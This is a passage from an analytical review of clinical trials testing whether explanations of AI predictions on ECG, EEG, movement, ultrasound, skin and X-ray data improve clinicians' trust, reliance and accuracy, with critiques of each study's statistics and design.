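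Readers changed their diagnosis after an explanation much more often when the system's advice was right than when it was wrong (effect size 0.52). This is encouraging because it suggests that they were using their own knowledge to judge the advice. However, readers who rated the explanations highly also tended to make more changes, both from wrong to right (correlation 0.52) and from right to wrong (correlation 0.39, not significant). Cabitza and colleagues report correlations and effect sizes rather than how many diagnoses the explanations corrected or made wrong, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy improved overall.

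The experiment used no model, so its explanations could not be faithful or unfaithful to one. It tested how cardiologists respond to plausible sentences, and they may respond differently to a coloured map over a signal. The 2022 paper mentions preliminary results from another study by the group, in which visual explanations seemed to make users slightly less confident in their final decisions. Lower confidence would be welcome when a decision was wrong, but the paper doesn't report the result separately for right and wrong decisions.

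### Eleven out of twelve

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result on trust, from a survey of 12 practising cardiologists. The system, meant for wearable heart monitors, measures 40 features of each heartbeat, such as the width of the main spike, and classifies the beat with a set of decision trees. A large language model then turns the features' SHAP scores into a short written report.

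| Statement | Cardiologists who agreed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 |
| The report increases trust | 11 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 |
| I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 |
| It provides new clinical insights | 7 |

The result on trust is weak mainly because all 12 cardiologists saw the reports, so there was no comparison group that saw the predictions alone. The team also didn't measure the cardiologists' trust before and after they saw the reports. Instead, it asked them whether they agreed that their trust had increased. They may have felt pressure to please the researchers, as people can in interviews.

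The survey didn't record diagnoses, so it can't show whether the reports helped cardiologists read heartbeats correctly. The two reports printed in the paper both explain correct predictions, one for a normal beat and the other for a premature beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. Khalid and colleagues don't mention including any wrong predictions. If they included none, the survey couldn't test whether the cardiologists would trust wrong predictions less.

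It is also unclear what the cardiologists were trusting. In the premature beat example, the displayed prediction was "anomaly", with 92% confidence. SHAP attributed it mostly to a main spike 162 milliseconds wide and an inverted T wave. The language model wrote that these strongly indicated a premature ventricular contraction. That specific diagnosis seems to have come from the language model's general medical knowledge, so the cardiologists may have been responding to a well-written paragraph as much as to the attributions.

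Even taken at face value, the answers are less favorable than the headline figure, since at least two of the 11 who reported more trust did not agree that they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. In the table of results, Khalid and colleagues fairly describe the survey as formative and not a prospective clinical validation, but elsewhere in the paper they treat it as evidence that the reports solve the black-box problem.

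The cardiologists' approval may be due partly to the features themselves. The most influential feature overall was the width of the main spike, which cardiologists already use to recognise abnormal beats, so their approval may not extend to maps of raw ankle readings.

### Brain signals

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured clinicians' accuracy directly in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. Patients in intensive care can have seizures, or seizure-like patterns of brain activity, that are visible only on an EEG. Even experts find these patterns hard to classify, and the 124 people who labelled the team's data agreed with one another only 52% of the time on average.

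The team trained a neural network to sort 50-second recordings into seizures, four related patterns and "other". Its explanations are prototypes, real recordings that the network has learned to use as reference cases. There are 45 of them: five typical examples of each of the six classes, and one in-between example for each of the 15 possible pairs of classes. For each new recording, the network goes through these steps:

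1. It converts the recording into a list of 1,275 numbers.
2. It compares that list with the list for each prototype. The similarity score is 0 for unrelated recordings and 64 for identical ones.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight for each class. At the start of training, a seizure prototype has a weight of +1 for seizures and −1 for every other class. A similarity of 40 would therefore add 40 to the seizure score and take 40 off the others.
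4. It adds up the scores for each class and turns them into probabilities.

The explanation "this is a seizure because it resembles that seizure" therefore describes a calculation the network performs, whereas an attribution map is added afterwards. Barnett and colleagues call this perfect fidelity, but that is true only of the network's last steps. What counts as similar depends on the network's 1,275 numbers, and they acknowledge that clinicians must infer what made the two recordings alike.

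Eight people, none of them EEG experts, completed the experiment. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from neurology and dermatology. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. With the AI, the screen showed the network's probability for each class and one comparable prototype. Average accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it. Guessing would have scored about 17%, since the six classes were equally common.

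Practice can't explain the gain, because some users had the AI in the first round and others in the second. The averages below come from the paper's results for individual users.

| Round with AI | Users | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5 | 45.6% | 72.6% | 27 points |
| First | 3 | 49.3% | 69.3% | 20 points |

Practice would inflate the gain in the top row and shrink it in the bottom row. If practice had the same effect in both groups, averaging the two rows cancels it and leaves a gain of about 23 points. The group as a whole improved, but the improvement is less certain for each person. Barnett and colleagues report that all eight improved significantly, but they used one-sided tests, and one user's rise from 56% to 67% would not reach the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

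These results don't show that the prototypes helped, because the comparison was with no AI at all and the gain combines the effects of the probabilities and the example recording. A user who ignored the prototype and always picked the class with the highest probability would also have improved, by an amount that depends on how often the network was right. The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy on those 100 recordings, so it is unclear whether users did better or worse than they would have by copying its predictions.

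A few comments from users suggest that much of the benefit came from the probabilities. One user found them useful, and another thought the AI was weakest at finding a comparable EEG, which was the explanation. But users took longer with the AI (32 seconds per recording, compared with 25 without it), so they were probably not just copying its answer. They also responded very differently to identical advice. The highest score with the AI was 82% and the lowest was 59%, although those two users had scored similarly without it, at 48% and 44%.

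A third round with the probabilities but no prototype would have separated the effect of the probabilities from that of the prototype. The team also had an older black-box network for the same task, with an average AUROC of 0.89 against 0.91 for the new one. Giving some users the older network's probabilities would have shown whether an explained model helps people more than an unexplained one that performs nearly as well.

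### Movement after a stroke

The experiment that best separates a prediction from its explanation comes from physical rehabilitation. Therapists usually judge by eye how well a stroke patient can move an arm. *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2020) describes software that scores three exercises, such as raising a hand to the mouth. It gives each exercise 0, 1 or 2 for range of motion, for smoothness and for compensation, which means using other parts of the body to make up for a weak arm. The data came from a Kinect, a depth camera that tracks the joints, so the patients wore no sensors. The model was a simple neural network, not a transformer.

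Seven therapists from four rehabilitation centres each assessed 45 videos of 15 patients. They saw a third of the videos alone, a third with the predicted scores, and a third with the scores and an analysis. The analysis included a chart that compared the patient's weak and healthy arms on three measurements, which an algorithm had picked out as important for that movement. It also included still images of the relevant moments and graphs of how the joints moved.

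| | Video only | Video and scores | Video, scores and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between therapists (F1) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.55 | 5.73 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.60 | 3.83 | 4.73 |
| Seconds per assessment | 79 | 98 | 95 |
| Seconds spent on the video | 79 | 82 | 47 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the analysis made the therapists more consistent, because agreement was significantly higher with the full system than with video alone, while the improvement from the scores without the analysis fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Testing the effect of the analysis requires comparing agreement with the scores alone (0.69) to agreement with the full system (0.71), and they report no significance test for that difference. About three fifths of the improvement over video alone had already appeared with the scores alone.

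Greater agreement among the therapists does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. The model learned from the ratings of one therapist, who did not take part in the experiment, and matched her ratings with an F1 of 0.83. If all seven therapists in the experiment moved towards the model's scores, they would agree more with one another whether or not her ratings were right.

Trust was lower with unexplained scores than with no scores, and adding the analysis brought it back to about where it had started, although none of the differences was significant with so few people. If a larger study found the same pattern, the benefit of explaining a prediction would be to restore the trust lost by showing it unexplained, and a clinic could also avoid that loss by not showing the prediction.

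More worryingly, therapists spent 47 seconds on the video with the analysis, compared with 82 without it. One therapist reported relying more on the analysis and replaying the video less after getting used to it. This saves effort if the charts are right, but a therapist who watches less is also less likely to notice something the software missed.

The same therapist did catch one such omission. The compensation predictions were sometimes wrong for patients who leaned sideways, and the analysis showed that the software hadn't used a measurement of sideways lean, so the therapist suggested adding it. Over the session, the therapists also learned to rely more on the range of motion scores than on the smoothness and compensation scores. Appropriate reliance requires this kind of adjustment, but the evidence for it comes from interviews, and Lee and colleagues didn't count how often therapists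 accepted wrong scores.

The analysis may also have helped therapists without explaining why the model gave a particular score. Its charts showed how far the patient's elbow bent and how steadily the wrist moved, which is useful clinical information even without a prediction. A fourth condition, with the analysis but no scores, would have shown how much of the benefit came from these measurements.

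In a later experiment on the same task, Min Hun Lee, who led the 2020 study, and Chong Jun Chew (2023) tested how seven therapists and ten people without clinical training responded to wrong predictions. They compared lists of the important features with counterfactual explanations, which show how the movement would have to change for the score to change. Both groups followed wrong predictions too often, but counterfactuals reduced this over-reliance by 21% compared with feature lists. Both kinds of explanation came with a prediction, so the result shows only a difference between explanations. Seven therapists are also too few to establish that counterfactuals are better, especially since the cardiologists interviewed by Haas and colleagues found counterfactual tables slow to read and easy to misunderstand.

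### Digital biomarkers from a card game

In *Will Health Experts Adopt a Clinical Decision Support System*, Chen, Verbert and colleagues (2025) had 12 health professionals try a dashboard that showed predictions of mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking or memory that leaves people able to manage daily life. The predictions were based on records of how people play Solitaire on a screen, which the researchers call digital biomarkers, rather than on measurements of the body. The dashboard presented the predictions with feature importance, counterfactuals and comparisons with data from other people.

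This was a qualitative study of whether the professionals would adopt such a tool. It didn't test clinical efficacy or measure how explanations changed diagnoses. The professionals valued seeing a patient's own change over time alongside the normal range for the population. They tended to accept the algorithm as a black box, but cared a great deal about the data used to train it and wanted to see how uncertain each prediction was, neither of which an attribution map shows. Several of the brain stimulation specialists whom Schopp and colleagues interviewed had the same priorities.

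### Transformers and worn motion sensors

No published experiment seems to have tested attribution maps from a transformer on inertial data with clinicians, although a small or recent study may have done so. In the closest work, the specialists who worked with Chi and colleagues named patterns inside a freezing detector but did not use explanations to judge its alarms, while Odonga and colleagues used camera recordings and judged their tremor explanations themselves.

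Nguyen and colleagues went furthest in designing a screen for clinicians who disagree with a gait prediction. A clinician can object that the input data are wrong, that the prediction conflicts with medical knowledge or that the model's reasoning is flawed, and a language model must respond. But no clinician has tested the screen yet, and the model behind it is not a transformer.

Results from heart and brain recordings may not apply to an ankle sensor. Cardiologists are trained to read electrocardiograms, so they can compare a heatmap with the trace, whereas neurologists judge freezing of gait by watching the patient.

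The design that Lee and colleagues used would suit this problem. Neurologists could watch video of patients walking, either by itself, with the detector's alarms, or with the alarms and an attribution map over the ankle signal. The video would give them an independent way to judge each alarm. Some of the maps should come from unrelated windows of signal, as a placebo. Cabitza and colleagues call for research on explanations that seem valuable but contain no real information. The readers in their own study had difficulty with faulty explanations, which suggests that many clinicians would not notice the switch.

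Such an experiment would need many more wrong predictions than occur in normal use. If the detector were right about 90% of the clips and seven neurologists each saw 15 clips in each condition, the group would see only ten or eleven errors per condition. The researchers would have to select errors deliberately to learn whether a map helps anyone reject a false alarm, and they could not tell the neurologists how many to expect.

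## Larger trials with medical images and patient records

Most experiments with sensor signals were small, and few separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it came with. Researchers have run larger trials with X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs of skin, some with hundreds of participants, and several of these separated the two effects.

These trials did not include movement signals, so their results apply to them only in part. Doctors' habits with advice are probably similar for both, since a doctor who tends to accept a machine's answer about an X-ray is unlikely to be more suspicious of one about an ankle signal. But doctors may be less able to check the explanation, because a heatmap is harder to judge on an ankle signal than on an X-ray. If heatmaps fail to protect doctors from bad predictions on X-rays, they will probably fail on ankle signals too.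 Success on X-rays would be weaker evidence that heatmaps help with ankle signals, because it might come partly from doctors' skill with images.

### Heatmaps that showed a broken model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the larger trials, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

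Each participant was assigned nine patients. Two came without AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy, and one came with advice from a fictional colleague. The other six came with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone.

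The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. This is a real example of the problem with the rattling ankle strap. If explanations let clinicians catch bad models, the heatmap should have helped them catch this one.

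Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased models by 2.3 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The difference was not significant, and even the top of that range would leave the participants below their accuracy without AI. Heatmaps could still be useful, though, since the interval includes a recovery of about seven of the eleven points lost. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice such obvious heatmaps and ignore the predictions.

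The four averages also give a rough estimate of the share of biased predictions above which the AI would do more harm than good. This limit is about one in five with predictions alone and about one in three with heatmaps. The estimates are rough because the intervals around the averages are wide.

Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning participants more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. The equivalent error with a freezing detector would be a neurologist accepting its false alarms.

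Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A hospital doctor who sees highlighted collarbones may not realise that the model is faulty. Some participants may also have assumed that the network had found something in the bones that a person would miss. Radiologists might have done better. The participants were also younger than the average clinician and were answering a web survey instead of treating patients.

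Three biased cases also give clinicians little chance to spot a pattern. Twenty 80-year-olds in a row with high pneumonia scores would arouse suspicion, but one would not. A neurologist who reviews a month of freezing alarms might therefore notice a bias that isn't visible in any single heatmap.

### Ten sonographers and the same advice

Averages like Jabbour's can hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, recruited only ten clinicians (nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar), but recorded their accuracy, behaviour and trust separately. The clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head to do this, so none of them had trained to do it by eye.

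The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They saw each image alone in the first stage, with the model's estimate in the second, and with both the estimate and its explanation in the third. The model compared parts of the image with parts of its training images, much like the EEG network that used prototypes to explain its predictions. The explanation showed the matching parts with heatmaps.

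Two measures of reliance need explaining. "Agreement" is the share of a participant's estimates that fell within the two-week range the model gave. "Weight of advice" measures how far a participant moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A participant who first estimates 210 days, sees the model's prediction of 200 and settles on 203 has a weight of 7/10, or 0.7. A weight of 0 means the participant kept the first estimate, and 1 means the participant adopted the model's prediction.

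| | Image only | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own estimate, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates cut the error by a third. The explanations did not significantly change error, reliance or trust. Only confidence rose significantly, and Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have felt more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

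With the explanations, six participants made smaller errors and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Nicolson and colleagues compared the two stages with a test meant for separate groups, although the same ten people took part in both. A paired test on the ten changes they reported gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% interval for the average change from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The conclusion stays the same, but a useful average benefit remains possible.

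One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, and that person's error fell by 7.1 days. Another, who said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and that person's error rose by 4.4 days. The model's own average error was only 9.4 days, so anything that persuaded people to copy it would have improved their estimates, whether or not it explained anything.

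Nicolson and colleagues also define appropriate reliance for estimates that are never simply right or wrong. They count reliance as appropriate if the participant moved towards the model when the model was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, or did not move towards it when the model was further away. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant.

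The definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a correct estimate, but it can reward people for following the model blindly. Someone who always moved towards the model would get a score equal to the share of images on which its estimate was more accurate than their own, and in this case that was most images.

Nothing the team knew beforehand about participants, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who called the explanations helpful afterwards tended to have improved (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). Participants also became less comfortable with using such software in their own practice, with average agreement falling from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study.

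### Fluent explanations for lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether medical training protects people from a bad explanation. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a new title. It had four kinds of support, and each participant received only one:

- the model's prediction and its confidence
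- the same with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the same with similar images that carried the predicted label
- the same with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images

The written explanations were plausible but had no direct connection to how the classifier reached its predictions. GPT-4V gave reasons why a prediction might be right, even when it was wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, a classic warning sign.

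In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether they showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was a vision transformer, and the researchers chose the images so that it was right on 10 of the 12. The participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of support.

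| Support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people more likely to follow the AI. When the AI was wrong, written explanations hurt significantly more than the plain prediction. Heatmaps hardly differed from the plain prediction, whether the AI was right or wrong.

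The written explanation does better in the overall column only because the AI was right so often. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, the written explanation would do better than the plain prediction when the model was right more than about 58% of the time, and worse below that. The calculation also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equal mistakes, though patients would not consider them equally serious.

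In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each of 12 photographs without a list of options. They could give three answers in order of preference. The model, this time a convolutional network, was about 79% accurate. The doctors' first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases without the model. With it, their accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the plain prediction and 17.7 with written explanations.

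MIT's news office reported that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). On average they did, but only about 38 doctors received each kind of support. Doctors given a written explanation did 8.1 points worse than those given the plain prediction, a difference that was not significant (95% interval: 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better).

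Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions barely affected the doctors, whatever the explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the doctors' accuracy started at 11.5% and so could not have fallen as far as that of the lay people, who started at almost 70%.

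A similar problem affects the finding that the participants who deferred most to the AI were those who had done worst without it. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. Someone who is bad at the task will often do that without any AI. If the doctors had ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right, about three quarters of them would still have counted as deferential.

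Better evidence for the value of experience comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

The doctors' bigger problem may have been relying too little on the model. The model's answer was right about 79% of the time, but the doctors' first answer was right only about a third of the time with its help. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, which suggests that many listed the model's diagnosis below their own.

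Written explanations did have one benefit, which was to give doctors a better idea of when they were likely to be right. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

Half the participants in each experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, and half answered after. The order did not affect final accuracy, but the share of deferential doctors was 19 points higher when an AI answer with a written explanation came first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. For example, a neurologist could mark the freezes in a video of the patient before opening the detector's list of alarms.

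### More explanation and different kinds of explanation

If explanations help, more detail might be expected to help more. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then with four versions of an AI tool that each showed more than the last:

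1. the predicted class
2. the probability of each class
3. the estimated position of the tumour as well
4. the position with areas of high and low confidence

Clinicians did better with any version of the tool than without it. They were right 73.6% of the time with the first version. Adding probabilities made no difference, but accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the tool added the tumour's position and was still 6.8 points lower with the fourth version. Both falls were significant. The fourth version also took clinicians about 55% longer and was harder to understand. Trust in the suggestions stayed at about 3 out of 5, so a developer who measured only trust would have missed the drop in accuracy.

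The study's design leaves the cause uncertain. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed. Each version also had only ten images, so a fall of seven points is less than one image per clinician. One harder image, or one extra mistake by the AI, which was right 81% of the time, could explain it. Rezaeian and colleagues could have avoided both problems by shuffling the order of the versions and the images.

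A randomised trial published in 2024 avoided order effects by giving each participant only one kind of support. It compared 81 members of two American neurology societies with 284 people from the general population. Everyone received recommendations from the software and was randomly assigned either no explanation or one of seven kinds: decision trees, agreement among a crowd, similar cases, probability scores, counterfactuals, feature importance or sentences built from a template.

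The neurology participants found decision trees easier to understand than probability scores. But the kind of explanation did not predict how well people did on the test. The 81 neurology participants were split across eight conditions, with only about ten in each, so the trial could have missed small or moderate differences.

The trial's oddest result is that participants who found the software more explainable performed worse, as did those with more experience in neurology. By contrast, Nicolson and colleagues found that participants who liked the explanations improved. The quality of the advice may explain the difference. The sonographers in that study had a model that was far more accurate than they were, so being persuaded by it helped them. Experienced neurologists would gain less from being persuaded, and might do worse if the advice was worse than their own judgement.

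Experiments with patient records have produced similar results. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier one on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. In another, on prescribing, clinicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

Some trials favour explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explained ones, a significant difference. But only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same. A related paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*,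 found that dermatologists also trusted the system more when its predictions came with explanations. These explanations were specific to dermatology and closely matched those that dermatologists gave themselves, which may be why they did better than ordinary heatmaps.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made them follow it more often, even a faulty explanation, would have raised their accuracy.

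### Why the reviews disagree

Two reviews survey the evidence. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covered all kinds of medical data but included only studies with at least 30 participants. They found 45, of which 19 looked at explanations. The table counts the studies by result.

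| Outcome | Better or higher | Mixed | No change | Worse or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence (Ud Din and colleagues) | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy (Ud Din and colleagues) | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice (Ud Din and colleagues) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust and related attitudes (Jackson and colleagues) | 4 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Performance (Jackson and colleagues) | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |

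In the imaging review, 73% of the studies that measured trust found an increase, compared with only four out of ten in the other review. Study size probably explains part of the gap. The median study in the imaging review had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of their 51 studies at high risk of bias.

Ud Din and colleagues also accepted studies that compared AI with explanations to no AI, so some of their positive results may be due to the predictions alone. In one study they list as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The predictions accounted for 5.2 points of the gain, and the 0.8 points added by the maps were not significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the maps, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect.

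Counting studies also gives a survey of a handful of clinicians the same weight as a careful experiment. Ud Din and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which would weight studies by size, but judged the studies too different to combine. Their reading of the better studies is much less favourable to heatmaps than the table is. In one of these studies, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work with chest X-rays for COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses.

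Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or medical concepts are more promising than heatmaps, because they make clinicians compare alternatives. The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The largest supporting experiment measured understanding, trust and satisfaction in 118 participants, whom Ud Din and colleagues describe as non-experts. In the dermatology trial, lay people were slightly more likely to follow wrong predictions when shown similar images than when shown heatmaps. Showing evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and trust calibration in one study, but that study had ten participants.

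Jackson and colleagues state in their abstract that explainable AI increased clinicians' trust, but it did so in only four of the ten studies that measured such attitudes. They are right that a fall in trust can be good. In two of the three studies where trust fell, it fell because the explanation accompanied incorrect advice.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

These trials show that trust, reliance and accuracy need not change together. In the breast cancer experiment, accuracy fell while trust stayed the same. Among the sonographers, stated trust fell while reliance and accuracy rose, though none of these changes was significant. People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding of six kinds of AI output.

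Evidence on over-reliance is scarcer than evidence on trust, because researchers have to show clinicians wrong predictions on purpose to get it. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested safety. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss a larger experiment, which they excluded from their counts because people had designed the explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. An eye-tracking study suggests one reason, since doctors did not spend more time looking at explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

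An invented example shows why more trust is the wrong goal. A neurologist judges whether each of 100 video clips shows freezing. On her own, she is right 70% of the time, whether or not the detector is right about the same clip. The table shows how many clips she gets right, depending on what she does when the detector disagrees with her.

| When they disagree, she | Detector right on 80 clips | Detector right on 50 clips |
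|---|---|---|
| keeps her own answer | 70 | 70 |
| follows the detector half the time | 75 | 60 |
| always follows the detector | 80 | 50 |
| follows the detector only when it is right | 94 | 85 |

Suppose an attractive heatmap moves her from the second row to the third. With the good detector, she gets five more clips right, and researchers running a trial would report that explanations improve accuracy. With the bad detector, she gets ten more wrong, even though the heatmap has the same effect on her. An explanation that moved her towards the bottom row would help with either detector.

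The case in the second column is plausible, because detectors often do worse on new patients. When Yang and colleagues tested their freezing detector outside Leuven, its agreement with experts on time spent frozen fell sharply. Clinicians who had come to trust the detector while it worked well would have been slower to notice the drop.

Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians trust the AI more when it can add more to their own judgement. They point out that experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less than juniors do and to have less to gain from it. To find out whether an explanation makes trust more appropriate, a study has to measure what clinicians think of the AI, whether they follow it, and how accurate they are with and without it. Only five of the 45 studies in their review measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

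## Sensor models used in care without explanations

FM-FoG's developers expect clinicians to hold back from acting on predictions that come without reasons. Hospitals and GP surgeries have already tested this expectation, largely by accident, by using several AI systems in routine care that read heart signals and give little or no explanation. None of the trials of these systems compared versions with and without explanations, so they can't measure the effect of leaving explanations out. But some recorded how often clinicians acted on the output, and two teams reported clinicians' reasons for not acting.

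### Heart attack alarms

In a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment, a blocked artery usually raises a section of the ECG trace called the ST segment. Hospitals track the door-to-balloon time, the time from the patient's arrival until a cardiologist reopens the artery with a balloon. ARISE, a randomised trial in Taiwan with more than 43,000 patients, tested whether an AI reading of the ECG would shorten this time. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports a median of 82 minutes with the AI and 96 without.

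The evidence is thinner than the size of the trial suggests. According to the review, the main result comes from only 77 patients in the AI group and 68 in the other group. The review also reports fewer cardiac deaths with the AI (odds ratio 0.73, p = 0.029), but its suggestion that faster, more consistent treatment contributed is doubtful. An odds ratio of 0.73 needs about 200 deaths to reach that p-value, more than the 145 patients behind the main result, so many of the deaths must have been among people whose treatment the alarm could not have sped up. In the team's first presentation of the trial, neither heart function nor length of stay differed significantly between the groups, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023).

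These summaries don't mention any explanation shown with the AI's reading, or report how often doctors overruled it. About one positive reading in ten was wrong. A cardiologist can usually tell whether a reading is right by looking for the raised segment on the ECG, so a heatmap of the same trace would add little.

Other heart attack alarms have missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. In an emergency department in Busan, South Korea, an AI system caught 96.7% of STEMIs, compared with 68.3% for doctors reading alone, but its specificity was lower (75.9% against 84.5%). *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes the set-up, in which doctors saw the AI's output only on alternate days. Somebody has to reread the trace after each alarm from a system like that.

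### Findings that doctors can't see on the trace

Low ejection fraction means the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. An echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) shows it clearly, but doctors can't reliably see it on an ECG. They therefore have to trust a model that detects it from an ECG more than they have to trust a STEMI alarm, which they can check against the ECG themselves.

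The Mayo Clinic tested an ECG screening model in a trial called EAGLE, which randomised 120 primary care teams. *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes four months of work with clinicians on the report that doctors would receive. The finished report gave a positive or negative result and, if positive, suggested considering an echocardiogram. It included a short description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions, but did not explain why the patient's ECG had produced a positive result.

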